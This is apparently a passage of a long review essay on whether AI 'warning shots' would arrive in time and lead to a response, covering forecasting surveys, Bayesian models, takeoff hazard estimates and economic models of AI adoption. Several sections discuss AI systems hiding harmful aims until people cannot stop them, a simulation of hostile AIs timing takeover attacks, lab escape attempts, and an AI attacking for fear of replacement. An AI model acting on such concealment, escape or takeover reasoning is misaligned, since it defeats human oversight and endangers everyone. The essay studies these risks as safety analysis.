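In the one-hour version, the concerned group thought an existential catastrophe would be less likely after the deaths, while the skeptics thought it would be 13 times as likely. The groups could have reached such different answers even if they agreed about the response. Suppose, in the earlier example, that the safe world carries no extinction risk and that two people both expect the response to a warning to halve the danger. One is already 95 percent sure that the world is dangerous and learns little from a warning, so the response has the larger effect, and this person puts the risk at 14.7 percent with a warning and 27.1 percent without one. The other initially sees only a 1 percent chance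 that the world is dangerous and learns much more from a warning. This person puts the risk at 0.44 percent with a warning and 0.15 percent without one, almost three times as high.

This fits Rosenberg and colleagues' explanation of the skeptics' views. The skeptics doubted that AI would do serious harm by 2030 and expected society to react well to early signs of trouble. Escalating warning shots would prove them wrong on both counts. A second, larger disaster suggests that the response to the first was not enough.

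The contrast did not hold in the ten-minute version, where the concerned group's estimate rose to 37 percent. An hour may have given people time to think about how governments would react, or the wording may have changed, as it did slightly for another question that the participants answered at both lengths. A ten-minute question labeled "Warning shot" also raised the concerned group's median, from 22 percent without the event to 32 percent with it. The group had only eleven people, so it would be unwise to rely on a change in either direction.

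The concerned group's median one-hour figures, 17 and 23.4 percent, are both below its initial 25 percent. One person couldn't consistently hold all three estimates, because their current estimate would have to lie between the two conditional ones. This can happen with medians because each may come from a different participant, and several participants changed their overall estimates during the project.

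Rosenberg and colleagues recognized that their conditional questions could be read in two ways. A participant could consider only the effect of the event itself, or also everything the event would reveal about the world in 2030. They believe most participants took the second reading. They give the example of AI regulation, which might reduce the risk but still be a sign that the risk is high, if governments passed it only because AI had become alarming.

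Some participants described both effects. One question was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar project would find by the end of 2030 that leading systems could replicate on their own, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. A member of the concerned group thought such a finding would make good policy more likely but also mean powerful AI was arriving sooner, and wrote, "I don't know how it all washes out". Another was slightly reassured that the testers would have caught the behavior. A skeptic expected people to put more work into alignment and safeguards.

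Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates during the project, and three of them credited the growing attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. This is some evidence from an actual response, though a popular product prompted it rather than a disaster.

### Aldred's objection

When the Forecasting Research Institute summarized *Conditional Trees* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader, Will Aldred, was surprised that the experts thought extinction more than twice as likely after a warning shot. Aldred accepted that a warning shot probably means we live in a world where AI is more dangerous, but argued that it could also spur AI companies, policymakers and the public to act, perhaps enough to lower the risk overall. It was far from clear to Aldred which effect was larger, and he asked whether the experts had expected a weak reaction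 or had not considered one.

The institute replied that only 4 to 6 experts had answered each question, so nobody should read much into a particular number. It added that the warning was specifically about administrative disempowerment, which might not provoke a useful reaction or might be especially hard to recover from. It also said that in the adversarial collaboration, where many of the concerned participants were the same people, escalating warning shots had lowered the estimate, mostly for the reasons Aldred gave.

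The point about sample size is the strongest. It is also plausible that some kinds of harm provoke a better reaction, since a government may defend its software after it freezes thousands of bank accounts but would struggle to defend a system that had killed thousands of people. But the comparison with the other study supports this less than the reply suggests. The reply cited only the direction of the one-hour result and left out that the ten-minute result went the other way. The two studies also measured different outcomes, as one counted only extinction and the other included permanent collapse.

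Aldred's question about the experts' reasoning therefore remains open. Nobody asked them to separate what a warning would reveal from what it would change.

The main forecasts are also old by the standards of AI, since they date from 2023, before the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026. When seven of the superforecasters returned in early 2024 to consider combinations of events, their average estimate of the risk of extinction had already risen to 0.94 percent, from 0.25 percent in the main survey. Two people accounted for most of the increase, and one of them had gone from 1 percent to 4.2 percent.

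### When no warning comes

If a warning is evidence of danger, its absence must be evidence of safety. In the opening example, a warning raises the chance that the world is dangerous from 50 percent to 75, and a quiet period lowers it to about 33. This is because today's estimate must equal the average of the two later estimates, weighted by how likely each is: 0.4 × 75 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 50.

Therefore, the more likely people thought a warning was, the more they learn when none comes. In the one-hour version of the METR question, the concerned group gave the finding a 25 percent chance, and its median estimate of existential catastrophe would fall from 25 to 22.8 percent if the finding never came. The skeptics gave the finding a 1 percent chance, and their estimate of existential catastrophe would be ten times as high if it happened. Someone with the skeptics' median answers would go from 0.10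 percent to only about 0.09 percent if a decade passed without the finding.

This was the best question in the study for reducing disagreement. For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant, it would bring the two closer together on average than any other question, but it would close only about 5 percent of the gap for a typical pair. Most of the expected agreement came from futures in which testers found nothing and the concerned participants became slightly less worried.

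People should be more reassured if warnings stay absent for longer, or if several kinds are absent. The experts in *Conditional Trees* would lower their estimate of extinction by about 40 percent if no power-seeking warning shot happened by 2050. The superforecasters who considered combinations would lower theirs by about 70 percent if none of four events happened: the three warning shots described above and a judgment by experts that pathogens capable of causing extinction would become feasible and cheap.

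All of this assumes that dangerous systems are more likely than safe ones to cause visible trouble. Aldred noted the counterargument that the most dangerous AIs will probably be good at avoiding warning shots. A system with harmful aims might behave well while it is weak, because people would otherwise correct it or shut it down, and act on those aims only once nobody could stop it. AI safety researchers call this a "treacherous turn".

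In the example, each quiet period halves the odds that the world is dangerous. If the periods are independent, three in a row reduce the probability of danger from 50 percent to 11 percent.

Now suppose that in half of the dangerous worlds the systems hide their aims so well that warnings are no more common than in the safe world. After three quiet periods, the chance that the world is dangerous is still 36 percent, and it stays above one third however long the quiet lasts. Quiet periods are evidence against dangerous systems that would have shown themselves, but they cannot distinguish systems that hide their aims from safe ones. After the three periods, hidden aims account for almost nine tenths of the remaining probability of danger, up from half at the start.

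If concealment made warnings rarer in the dangerous world than in the safe one, a period without warnings would be evidence of danger. With a warning probability of 0.1 in the dangerous world and 0.2 in the safe one, such a period raises the probability of danger from 50 percent to 53 percent. This is an extreme case, since a world with one well-hidden system would probably also contain many systems that were worse at hiding and still caused ordinary trouble.

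An absence of warnings is also more reassuring if people have looked hard for them. If skilled testers search for signs of danger and find none, that is better evidence of safety than a decade without a disaster, provided that their tests would have exposed a dangerous system that was trying to pass them.

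## Will a warning come early enough, and will it be recognized?

AI systems that hide their aims well may be preceded by weaker ones that hide them badly. Carlsmith expects most warning shots to come from these weaker systems, which are more likely to misbehave where people can catch them and are easier to stop. A laboratory that notices one of its systems has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet can shut that system down, but a system that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world would be much harder to remove.

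An early warning also gives researchers more time to work out what went wrong, and everyone else more time to decide how to respond. Carlsmith thinks researchers may put a lot of effort into provoking misbehavior in contained settings, where they can study it safely. But the most worrying behavior can't appear very early, because a system can't plan a treacherous turn until it knows what a test is, what its testers want and how its situation will change after release. In 2021, Carlsmith did not count false statements by OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as a warning shot.

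Warnings may become rarer as AI systems become more capable, even if the systems are no safer. If incidents stop only because systems have learned to conceal unsafe behavior, developers might wrongly conclude that they have solved the problem, or that the earlier incidents happened only because those systems were stupid.

A system that understands why money and computing power would help it may also understand that people will shut it down for taking them. Carlsmith notes that if it learns both at about the same time, the period of open misbehavior could be very short or never happen, even if AI improves gradually.

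Carlsmith also quotes a more hopeful argument from the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who said in 2020 that if progress is gradual, people should notice the problem well before it becomes catastrophic. Presumably they would then stop building systems that kept failing. The first part of this argument has held up fairly well. *Preparing for a warning shot* points out that early arguments about AI safety often assumed a quick jump from apparent safety to catastrophe, which looks less likely now that AI has proved very good at some things and poor at others.

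Carlsmith's doubts are mainly about the second part. Being able to spot a small child's lies doesn't prepare parents to catch an adult who is much cleverer than they are. Similarly, a cure for deception in weak systems might fail in strong ones, and a deceptive system would have good reason to make people think the cure had worked.

### Eighteen months, with most of the danger at the end

How early a warning has to come depends on when the danger does. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a "takeoff" that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The paper is mainly about competition between companies, but its hazard function is useful here:

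λ(t) = [h(F) + k(F) · dF/dt] · e^(−S)

F is the capability of the best AI, from 0 at the start of the takeoff to 1 at the end, and dF/dt is the rate at which it rises. As in Gan's earlier paper, h(F) is the monthly state hazard of AI already in use, and k(F) is the step hazard for each unit of capability gained. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both kinds of hazard. In Gan's main scenario, a year of safety research at the normal rate adds about 1.03 to S, which multiplies the hazard at every later level of capability by e^(−1.03), or about 0.36.

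At full speed, the takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, again meaning an irreversible loss of control. Progress speeds up because AI helps with the research and computing power keeps growing. AI takes about 15 months to get halfway up the capability scale and only 3 to cover the rest. Gan puts three quarters of the total hazard in the upper half of the scale, and therefore in those last 3 months.

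Suppose a warning leads to a response that halves the hazard from then on but doesn't change the speed of development. A 75 percent risk corresponds to a total hazard of ln 4, or about 1.39. If the response starts at month 15, a quarter of that hazard, 0.35, has already passed, and the response halves the remaining 1.04 to 0.52. The total is then 0.87, and the risk is 1 − e^(−0.87), or 58 percent. Gan's formulas give the other rows in the same way.

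| When the response starts | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Month 0 | 50% |
| Month 12 | 54% |
| Month 15 | 58% |
| Month 17 | 65% |
| Too late | 75% |

Waiting through the first year loses only 4 percentage points. Waiting from month 15 to the end loses 17, more than half of them in the last month.

A response that starts at month 12 would therefore be nearly as good as one that starts at once, but the warning has to come some time before the response. If governments need six months to act, a warning at month 9 lowers the risk to 58 percent, and a warning at month 12 does not lower it at all. Warnings may also tend to come late. If visible accidents become more common in proportion to the hazard, three quarters of them will also happen in the last three months.

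A pause late in the takeoff also reduces the risk less than an early one. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing, cuts the risk from 75 to 40 percent. The same formulas imply that a 12-month pause halfway up the capability scale would cut it only to 67 percent. The models already in use by then would still carry a state hazard of about 5 percent a month. If companies also withdrew those models, and this removed the state hazard completely, the risk would fall to 51 percent.

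These inputs are judgments rather than measurements. Gan took the 18 months, the 75 percent and the 40 percent from *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of regulatory proposals by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. The group offered the numbers "for the sake of example" and said it was "highly uncertain" about how fast a takeoff would go and how hard alignment would be. The three-quarters share is Gan's own assumption. Gan also tries a lower full-speed risk of 25 percent. If the timing of the hazard stays the same, the halving response then gives a risk of about 13 percent from month 0 and 16 percent from month 15.

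The takeoff might also be much slower. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project's published forecasts for this stretch have medians of 9 to 18 months, but their 90th percentiles range from 3.6 to 15.5 years. A government that needs six months to respond would be far less likely to respond too late if the takeoff lasted ten years.

The AI Futures Project would probably be more hopeful about a late pause than the 67 percent figure suggests. It argues that time is more valuable late in a takeoff, because by then AI systems are capable enough to help with alignment. In Gan's main scenario, a month of safety research adds the same amount of knowledge whenever it happens, so this benefit is left out. But the help would have to come from the same generation of systems that had just produced the warning.

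### Attacks that come too early

One reason to expect early warnings is that some hostile AIs might misjudge their chances of winning. A simulation posted on the Effective Altruism Forum starts with 1,000 AIs that secretly want to take over the world. Each estimates how many years of preparation it needs for a good chance of winning, and attacks when that time is up. The right answer is ten years. The AIs' estimates follow a bell curve centered on ten, with a standard deviation of two years, so about two thirds fall between eight and twelve.

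However, the first attack comes from the AI with the lowest estimate. Over many runs of the simulation, it most often comes at about 3.8 years, and never close to ten. Most of the AIs would have attacked at roughly the right time, but by then people have known about the danger for years.

With only ten hostile AIs, the first attack most often comes at about 7.5 years. With three, the first attack has a real chance of being well timed. Half of all estimates are ten years or longer, so there is a one in eight chance that all three AIs' estimates are that long, compared with about one in a thousand for ten AIs.

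In another version, developers release the AIs one after another over five years. The preparation an AI needs falls from ten years for the first to one year for the last, and later AIs are better at estimating it. In 10,000 runs, the median first attack came after 1.7 years and was 7.6 years premature, because the early, flawed systems had a head start that the better ones couldn't make up.

The author presents all these numbers as illustrations. The most doubtful assumption is that the AIs make their mistakes independently. A thousand copies of one model, or a thousand models with similar training, would probably tend to be wrong in the same direction. If a shared error accounted for nine tenths of the variance in the first version, the first attack would come after about eight years on average, and in about one case in seven it would not be premature.

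The simulation also produces only dates, so it doesn't show whether an attack would succeed. An AI that attacks six years too early will presumably fail, but one that attacks six months too early might win. An attack could also be so feeble that people mistake it for ordinary malware or laugh at it. The author thinks people would recognize the danger after a series of increasingly serious attacks, but such a series requires many hostile AIs. If hostile AIs are rare, warnings will be rare too, although there would then be many well-behaved AIs to help with defense.

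An AI might also wait to attack until it was almost certain of winning. The author doubts that every hostile AI would be so patient, because people might discover its plans while it waited, or a stronger AI with other goals might act first. An AI that expected its developer to replace it soon might attack even with little chance of winning. This is a good answer to Carlsmith's worry about clever systems that stay quiet, provided there are enough systems for some to be reckless.

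The author accepts that a sudden leap in capability would break the argument, and Gan's takeoff may be fast enough to do so. A first attack after 1.7 years (about 20 months) would come after an 18-month takeoff had finished. The comparison is rough, since AIs would presumably need less preparation in a faster takeoff. Even so, an attack that is years premature for the AI can still come too late to give people a useful warning.

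### Eight conditions for a useful warning

Even a warning that comes in time might not lead to anything. A framework published on the discussion forum LessWrong in 2026 lists eight conditions for an effective warning. The event must be likely, early enough for people to react, visceral, sudden and unexpected. People must attribute it to AI, and it must cause a backlash against AI development instead of enthusiasm for more. Someone must also have a suitable policy ready. The table applies these conditions to two disasters, largely following the framework's analysis.

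| Condition | AI-assisted pandemic | AI-assisted attack on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Plausible, as AI puts dangerous biology within reach of more people | Plausible, as hackers have cut off power and fuel before, even without AI |
| Timely | Doubtful, as governments may be too busy with the pandemic | Plausible, as attackers already have capable AI |
| Visceral | Yes | Yes, if it disrupts everyday life |
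| Sudden | Yes | Doubtful, if attacks get worse gradually |
| Unexpected | Yes | Doubtful, as experts have predicted it for years |
| Attributed to AI | Doubtful | Fairly likely |
| Causes a backlash | Doubtful, as AI would help to find treatments | Doubtful, as AI would help with defense |
| Response available | Depends on preparation | Depends on preparation |

The pandemic would shock people, but its cause would be hard to establish. Researchers still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and even about where the 1918 influenza started. An AI-designed virus might carry no sign of how its makers designed it. The best evidence would probably be in the AI company's records, but the company might soon delete a conversation unless its safety filters flag it as dangerous. Filters good enough to flag it might well have stopped the misuse. A careful attacker could also spread the work over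 several accounts, or run a model on a private computer, which would leave no records with any company.

With an attack on infrastructure, the problem is more that people may have seen similar attacks before. The framework compares two attacks that predate AI agents. In 2015, hackers cut the power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours, which made little lasting impression outside the security community. In 2021, criminals broke into the billing systems of the Colonial Pipeline, a major fuel supplier in the southeastern United States. The company shut down the pipeline even though the criminals never touched its controls, and the panic buying and lines at gas stations got the White House involved. Whether people remember an attack seems to depend more on how much it disrupts their lives than on how sophisticated it is.

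Neither disaster is likely to provoke much backlash against AI. People will want AI to speed up vaccines after a pandemic and to strengthen computer defenses after a cyberattack. If a hostile country is responsible, the public may direct its anger at that country instead of the technology. Under the framework, backlash could still grow if the attacks kept coming and AI-assisted defense visibly failed to stop them.

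The paper concludes that there may well be no warning shot that produces an adequate response. Its standard for an adequate response is high because it calls for an immediate halt to the development of more powerful general AI. A warning that led to much less, such as better security at AI companies, could still lower the extinction hazard.

Two of the conditions also conflict. A disaster has to surprise people to change their minds, but if it surprises everyone, nobody will have a policy ready. The best case is probably a disaster that specialists have prepared for but the public doesn't expect. The specialists would also need to agree on how to interpret it, and according to *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, several earlier warnings failed because even experts disagreed.

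### Would governments waste it?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022) that governments had already failed an easier test. They had not banned experiments that make viruses more dangerous, even after COVID-19 had killed millions of people. He said that about half a dozen researchers wanted to do these experiments, whereas the economic forces behind AI are enormous and the argument that it could be catastrophic is more abstract. He thought anyone counting on governments to respond to a warning should explain why sensible advisers will have so much more influence in 2041 than they had in 2021.

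In the replies on the Alignment Forum, Daniel Kokotajlo was convinced by the counterargument that a government can be good at one thing and bad at another, even when the second is easier. COVID-19 is only one example, so Kokotajlo suggested keeping some hope, perhaps 10 percent, that governments would behave sensibly about AI. Other commenters looked for better precedents, such as the bans on chemical weapons and ozone-depleting gases. But one of them remembered a finding by the researcher Anders Sandberg that things are easy to ban when nobody really wants them, and many people want AI.

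Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum added the Y2K computer bug, asteroid tracking and the American program to secure leftover Soviet weapons. In some of these cases, governments acted before any disaster. A defender of Soares answered that AI is harder than any of them, and quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, also of the institute, who contrasted AI with nuclear bombs, which do not produce more and more gold as their owners turn them up and then set fire to the atmosphere at some unknown setting.

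Other replies questioned whether governments were the right audience. A warning could persuade AI companies to slow down, or bring more researchers into alignment work, without any change in the law. This seems to me the most important gap in Soares's argument, since the COVID-19 example has little bearing on how companies or researchers would respond.

That answer is incomplete, though. When Soares's post appeared, a prediction market gave only a 7 percent chance that some prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028.

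Another commenter tried to estimate the chance that a warning shot would lead to a flourishing future, assuming that things will otherwise go badly. The commenter gave a 75 percent chance that at least one warning shot happens, a 50 percent chance that people working on AI safety have a good plan for it, a 35 percent chance that they have enough influence to get the plan carried out, and a 5 percent chance that the plan makes the difference between doom and a flourishing future. Multiplying the four gives 0.66 percent, which the commenter considered high for a single way of reducing AI risk.

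The estimate depends most on the last step, the chance that a well-executed plan succeeds. The other three steps multiply to about 13 percent, so if that chance were 25 percent, the result would be 3.3 percent. The commenter wrote the numbers down quickly and counted only plans from the AI safety community, leaving out anything governments or companies might do on their own. The calculation also omits warnings that make things worse.

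In *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that AI may cause disasters that people survive. But they argue that a superintelligence would not make clumsy mistakes, so any such disaster will come from a much weaker system, and people may draw the wrong lesson from it. For example, if a terrorist tricks an AI into helping to make a biological weapon, AI companies could say that the system was too stupid to notice the trick and that the solution is to build a smarter one.

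They also expect each warning to differ too little from the last to make news. AIs have already tried to escape in laboratory tests, though only occasionally and in contrived situations, and most people were unconcerned. A slightly more competent attempt will seem familiar. They point out that the damage an AI does is not proportional to its progress toward superintelligence, so an AI a tenth of the way there would not cause a tenth of the destruction.

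Even a clear failure may teach developers little. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the probable causes, and six of the seven later missions that attempted a Moon landing succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI companies cannot examine their systems this way and instead retrain them until the bad behavior becomes rare.

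They do allow that a minor disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence. Their precedent is the American invasion of Iraq after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Iraq had little to do with the attacks, but some officials already wanted to remove its government, and the attacks gave them an opportunity. A small AI disaster could give a similar opportunity to politicians who already wanted a ban, even if the AI responsible was nowhere near superintelligent. On this view, what people do before a warning matters more than how clear the warning is.

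The 2026 post *Warning shots* goes further and argues that no disaster is necessary. Politicians could wait for most other disasters to happen before acting because their own lives were not at stake, but uncontrolled AI could kill them too. The post compares this with nuclear weapons, whose power governments understood before anyone had set one off. A commenter doubted that people would reach such a conclusion by reasoning, since most change their beliefs only after a visceral experience, but thought that a vivid scenario, a film or even a video game might be enough.

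## How fast should a planner develop AI if disasters teach how dangerous it is?

A government that waits for a disaster before restraining AI still has to decide how fast AI should spread until then. Economists study this kind of choice by imagining a single planner who controls the whole economy and wants the best outcome for everyone. The planner doesn't know whether the technology is dangerous and learns partly by seeing whether anything goes wrong.

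### What a quiet year teaches

Suppose a technology is either safe, in which case it never causes a disaster, or dangerous, in which case disasters arrive at a constant rate λ per year. The planner starts with a probability μ₀ that it is dangerous. A safe technology is certain to get through t years without a disaster, and a dangerous one does so with probability e^(−λt). By Bayes' theorem, the probability of danger after t quiet years is

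μ(t) = μ₀e^(−λt) / (μ₀e^(−λt) + 1 − μ₀)

In other words, the odds of danger, μ/(1 − μ), shrink at the rate λ. In terms of the probability itself, this means

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

so the planner learns fastest when the two possibilities are equally likely, and more slowly as one of them comes to look almost certain. A disaster raises μ to 1 immediately, because a safe technology never causes one.

If the planner starts with a 20 percent probability that the technology is dangerous, and a dangerous technology causes disasters at a rate of 5 percent a year, that probability falls to 13 percent after ten years without a disaster, 8 percent after twenty and 3 percent after forty. A disaster in the forty-first year would raise it to 100 percent.

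Economists call this a "bad news" setting because the only news that can arrive is bad. According to *Disentangling Exploration from Exploitation* (2024), a theoretical paper on experimentation, people in this setting grow steadily more optimistic about a project and continue it indefinitely unless bad news comes.

### Forty years to adopt a new technology

Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) puts this learning rule into a model of an economy with many sectors, such as education and banking. Each sector uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. At some point the new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which is the model's "disaster." From then on, every sector that uses the new technology suffers damage in proportion to how capable it has become.

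Those sectors then try to switch back, but each gets stuck with probability η. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of secondary schools, which might be unable to remove language models even after it became clear that the models harmed learning. A stuck sector suffers the damage forever, while a sector that never adopted the technology suffers none.

In the version that they put numbers into, the planner should use the new technology in a sector when

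Q_N − Q_O > μλη · [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (D − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

Q_N and Q_O are the sector's output with the new and old technologies, g_N and g_O are their growth rates, and ρ is the rate at which the planner discounts the future. D is the sector's damage after a disaster, as a multiple of its output with the new technology. The left side is the extra output this year. The right side is the chance per year of a disaster that leaves the sector stuck, multiplied by the resulting loss. That loss is the old technology's lost output plus the damage in excess of the new technology's output.

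Acemoglu and Lensman use the same 20 percent and 5 percent as the example above. They chose 20 percent, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to cover lesser harms too. They also assume that half of the sectors get stuck, D ranges from 1 to 5, the old technology grows at 2 percent a year and the discount rate is 4 percent. If the new technology grows at 2.6 percent a year, the best policy takes about 40 years to bring it into every sector. At 3.8 percent, it takes almost 60 years.

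Adoption is gradual because sectors differ in how much damage they risk. It is also convex, meaning that it speeds up over time. With growth of 2.6 percent, their formula implies that no sector should adopt for the first 18 years, half should have adopted by about year 35, and the rest should follow in the next eight years. The damage the planner can tolerate is roughly inversely proportional to the probability of danger, μ, so it doubles when μ falls from 10 percent to 5, and doubles again when μ falls to 2.5. Each halving of μ takes about 14 years, but brings in more sectors than the one before.

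More surprisingly, a faster-growing technology should spread more slowly. The damage grows with the technology, so being stuck with a fast-growing one is much worse. In the formula, a permanent stream of damage is worth 71 times the current year's damage when the technology grows at 2.6 percent, and 500 times when it grows at 3.8 percent. Waiting a few years also loses relatively little of the benefit when most of it lies far in the future. The faster-growing technology starts to spread earlier, at about year 9, because it overtakes the old one sooner, but by about year 22 the slower-growing technology is in more sectors.

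This result holds only if damages are large. If a sector's damage is smaller than its output from the new technology, faster growth makes earlier adoption worthwhile. The size of the effect also depends heavily on the choice of 3.8 percent, which is very close to the 4 percent discount rate.

Private firms would adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. If each firm bore only the square root of D, for example, the slower technology would be in use in every sector after about 31 years instead of 43. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing the technology's use at a different rate in each sector or, if that is impractical, keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

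These results depend on the assumption that a disaster is equally likely however many sectors use the technology. The planner can therefore leave it unused for 18 years and still learn from the absence of a disaster. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption as a simplification because people can recognize many misuses before a technology is widespread. They accept that early adoption might speed up learning or increase the risk, and leave both possibilities to later work.

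### Learning by using it

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Joshua Gans (2024) assumes instead that harm shows up only when people use AI. (Gans is not the Li Gan whose takeoff models appear above.) In his two-period model, if AI is harmful, the planner's chance of finding out during the first period equals the share of the economy that uses it, so a planner who allows no use learns nothing.

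Suppose full use of AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period and does damage of 4 if AI is harmful. The planner thinks there is a 27 percent chance that AI is harmful, and counts the second period 0.9 times as much as the first. The expected damage is 1.08, slightly more than the benefit, so a planner who could learn nothing more would not use AI at all.

If people can stop using AI after finding out that it is harmful, Gans's planner should adopt it everywhere at once. This loses 0.08 on average in the first period, but the 73 percent chance that AI proves safe and brings a benefit in the second period is worth 0.66 today. Adopting AI everywhere is worthwhile as long as the chance of harm is below 39 percent. Without learning, the limit would be 25 percent.

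If adoption is permanent, the planner should adopt AI in about 45 percent of the economy, enough for a reasonable chance of discovering harm without being stuck with it everywhere. Someone who put the chance of harm at 20 percent would adopt fully if there were nothing to learn, but only to about 69 percent once learning is possible. The prospect of learning therefore makes an optimist more cautious and a mild pessimist bolder. Above about 28.5 percent, the planner should not start. (These figures come from Gans's payoffs, because the thresholds printed in the 2024 working paper contain algebra slips.)

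Gans argues that laboratory tests may not be enough, because they can reveal a system's direct effects but not how people change their behavior in response. In a school, for example, generative AI might make assessment harder and demotivate students, but over time it might also give them new, personalized ways to learn.

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) look for a way to learn from real users without exposing everyone to the risk. Their regulator can order a beta test, which releases the system to a limited number of people, and then approve the system or withdraw it. As the number of testers grows, the chance that the test produces information rises quickly at first and then levels off. In one version of their formula, a test with a quarter of the users needed for certainty has a 50 percent chance of doing so. When the risk is too high for immediate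 release, some testing is always worthwhile, because the first few testers add a lot of information and little harm.

They argue that the regulator should set these limits directly instead of taxing harm. Developers tend to be more optimistic than the public, so under a tax they would expect to pay little for damage and would release too much. They cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing of April 2026, which gave limited access to the company's Claude Mythos model, as an example of a restricted release meant to produce information about risks.

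### One belief, four answers

One of the three papers recommends waiting, another recommends adopting quickly, and the third recommends testing on a small group. They disagree mostly because they make different assumptions about whether people can discover the harm without wide use and whether they can undo it. The table keeps the numbers from the example, including the 27 percent chance of harm, and changes only those two assumptions. The second row assumes that a trial on 5 percent of users is certain to reveal any harm.

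| How the planner learns | Can people stop using AI later? | Best share of the economy to use AI in the first period |
|---|---|---|
| Time or laboratory work, without any use | Yes or no | 0% |
| A trial on 5 percent of users | Yes | 5% |
| Use, with wider use revealing more | No | 45% |
| Use, with wider use revealing more | Yes | 100% |

Acemoglu and Lensman argue for delay because a planner who can learn without any loss has no reason to accept even a small expected one. If a small trial reveals everything, using AI more widely adds to the expected loss and teaches nothing more. A trial also makes sense for people who think harm is much more likely. At a 60 percent chance of harm, full adoption would lose 1.4 in the first period for an expected gain of 0.36 later, while the trial would lose only 0.07 for the same expected gain.

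Guerreiro and colleagues discuss irreversible release only briefly, as a case in which the second period has no weight. Testing then has no value, and the planner must either release the system to everyone or forbid it. This seems too strict, because the planner could still use the result of a permanent trial to decide about everyone else. In the example with a 27 percent chance of harm, making the 5 percent trial permanent would lower its value only from 0.65 to 0.62.

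The economists' policy recommendations are more alike than their models. In the opinion piece *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans opposed a pause but recommended small-scale experiments while it was still possible to limit the damage. Guerreiro and colleagues propose something similar.

### Waiting for the first disaster

A "wait and see" policy lets development continue until the first serious disaster, then stops it. It works well if the disaster is something like trading software crashing a stock exchange for an afternoon, because everyone survives, the cause is fairly easy to find, and the exchange can switch the software off.

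With AI, the first serious event might cause extinction. The earlier planner sees a 20 percent chance that the technology is dangerous, and expects a dangerous technology to cause serious events at a rate of 5 percent a year. The table shows the risk of extinction over thirty years, depending on what share of those events would kill everyone. It assumes that stopping development removes the danger completely.

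| Share of serious events that cause extinction | Never stop | Stop after the first survivable disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 0.16% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 1.6% |
| 50% | 10.6% | 7.8% |
| 100% | 15.5% | 15.5% |

A wait-and-see policy stops AI development only after a serious event. When few serious events cause extinction, the risk of extinction is small, and the policy removes almost half of it. When half of them do, the risk is large, and the policy removes about a quarter of it. When all of them do, the policy doesn't reduce the risk, because nobody survives the first event to stop development.

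The survivors must also understand what happened and be able to shut the AI systems down. If one event in ten is fatal and only half of the survivable disasters lead to a successful shutdown, the risk is 2.0 percent instead of 1.6 percent. A shutdown might fail because people blame something else, or because hospitals and banks can no longer work without the systems. Gans adds that by the time an AI design's harm appears, the design may be so far ahead of others that regulators have no good alternative to promote. He compares this to nuclear power, where military criteria influenced early technology choices that were then hard to change.

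Expecting a warning can also make people take more risk before it comes. Suppose society refuses to accept more than a 2 percent risk of extinction over the thirty years. In the row where one event in ten is fatal, the risk is 2.8 percent if development never stops and 1.6 percent if a disaster stops it, so society would go ahead only if it expected to stop after a disaster. If it then failed to stop, it would have taken a risk it would have rejected at the start.

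The same thing happens in Gans's model. A planner who sees a 35 percent chance of harm should adopt AI everywhere if the harm is certain to become apparent in time, for an expected gain of 0.19. If it becomes apparent in only half of cases, the same decision has an expected loss of 0.29, and the highest acceptable chance of harm falls from 39 percent to 30 percent. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar bet in a 2025 interview that Guerreiro and colleagues quote, saying that the only way to address the risks properly is "to ship product and learn".

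Quiet years can mislead a planner too, if the technology keeps changing. Acemoglu and Lensman's new technology improves every year, but whether it is dangerous is settled at the start, so a good record with weak versions counts fully in favor of strong ones. Suppose instead that each year brings a 1 percent chance that a safe technology becomes dangerous, perhaps because a new generation of AI can do something that earlier ones could not. The learning rule becomes

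dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ) + 0.01(1 − μ)

With λ at 5 percent, the two terms cancel when μ is 20 percent. A planner who starts with μ at 20 percent never becomes more confident, no matter how long the world goes without a disaster. In Acemoglu and Lensman's formula, the technology that grows at 2.6 percent a year would then never reach more than 70 percent of sectors, and the one that grows at 3.8 percent would never reach more than 10 percent.

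Learning about AI's dangers without using it is also less plausible for extinction than for ordinary misuse. Researchers might discover in a laboratory that a chatbot helps criminals write convincing scam emails. But if the danger of extinction comes from a system much more capable than any that exists, they will learn very little about it while nobody builds one.

### Speed limits and research in advance

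*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning. In its model, information arrives as time passes and as a company scales up its technology, and nobody can scale it back down. The company gains more than society if things go well, or suffers less if they go badly, and it may know things the regulator doesn't.

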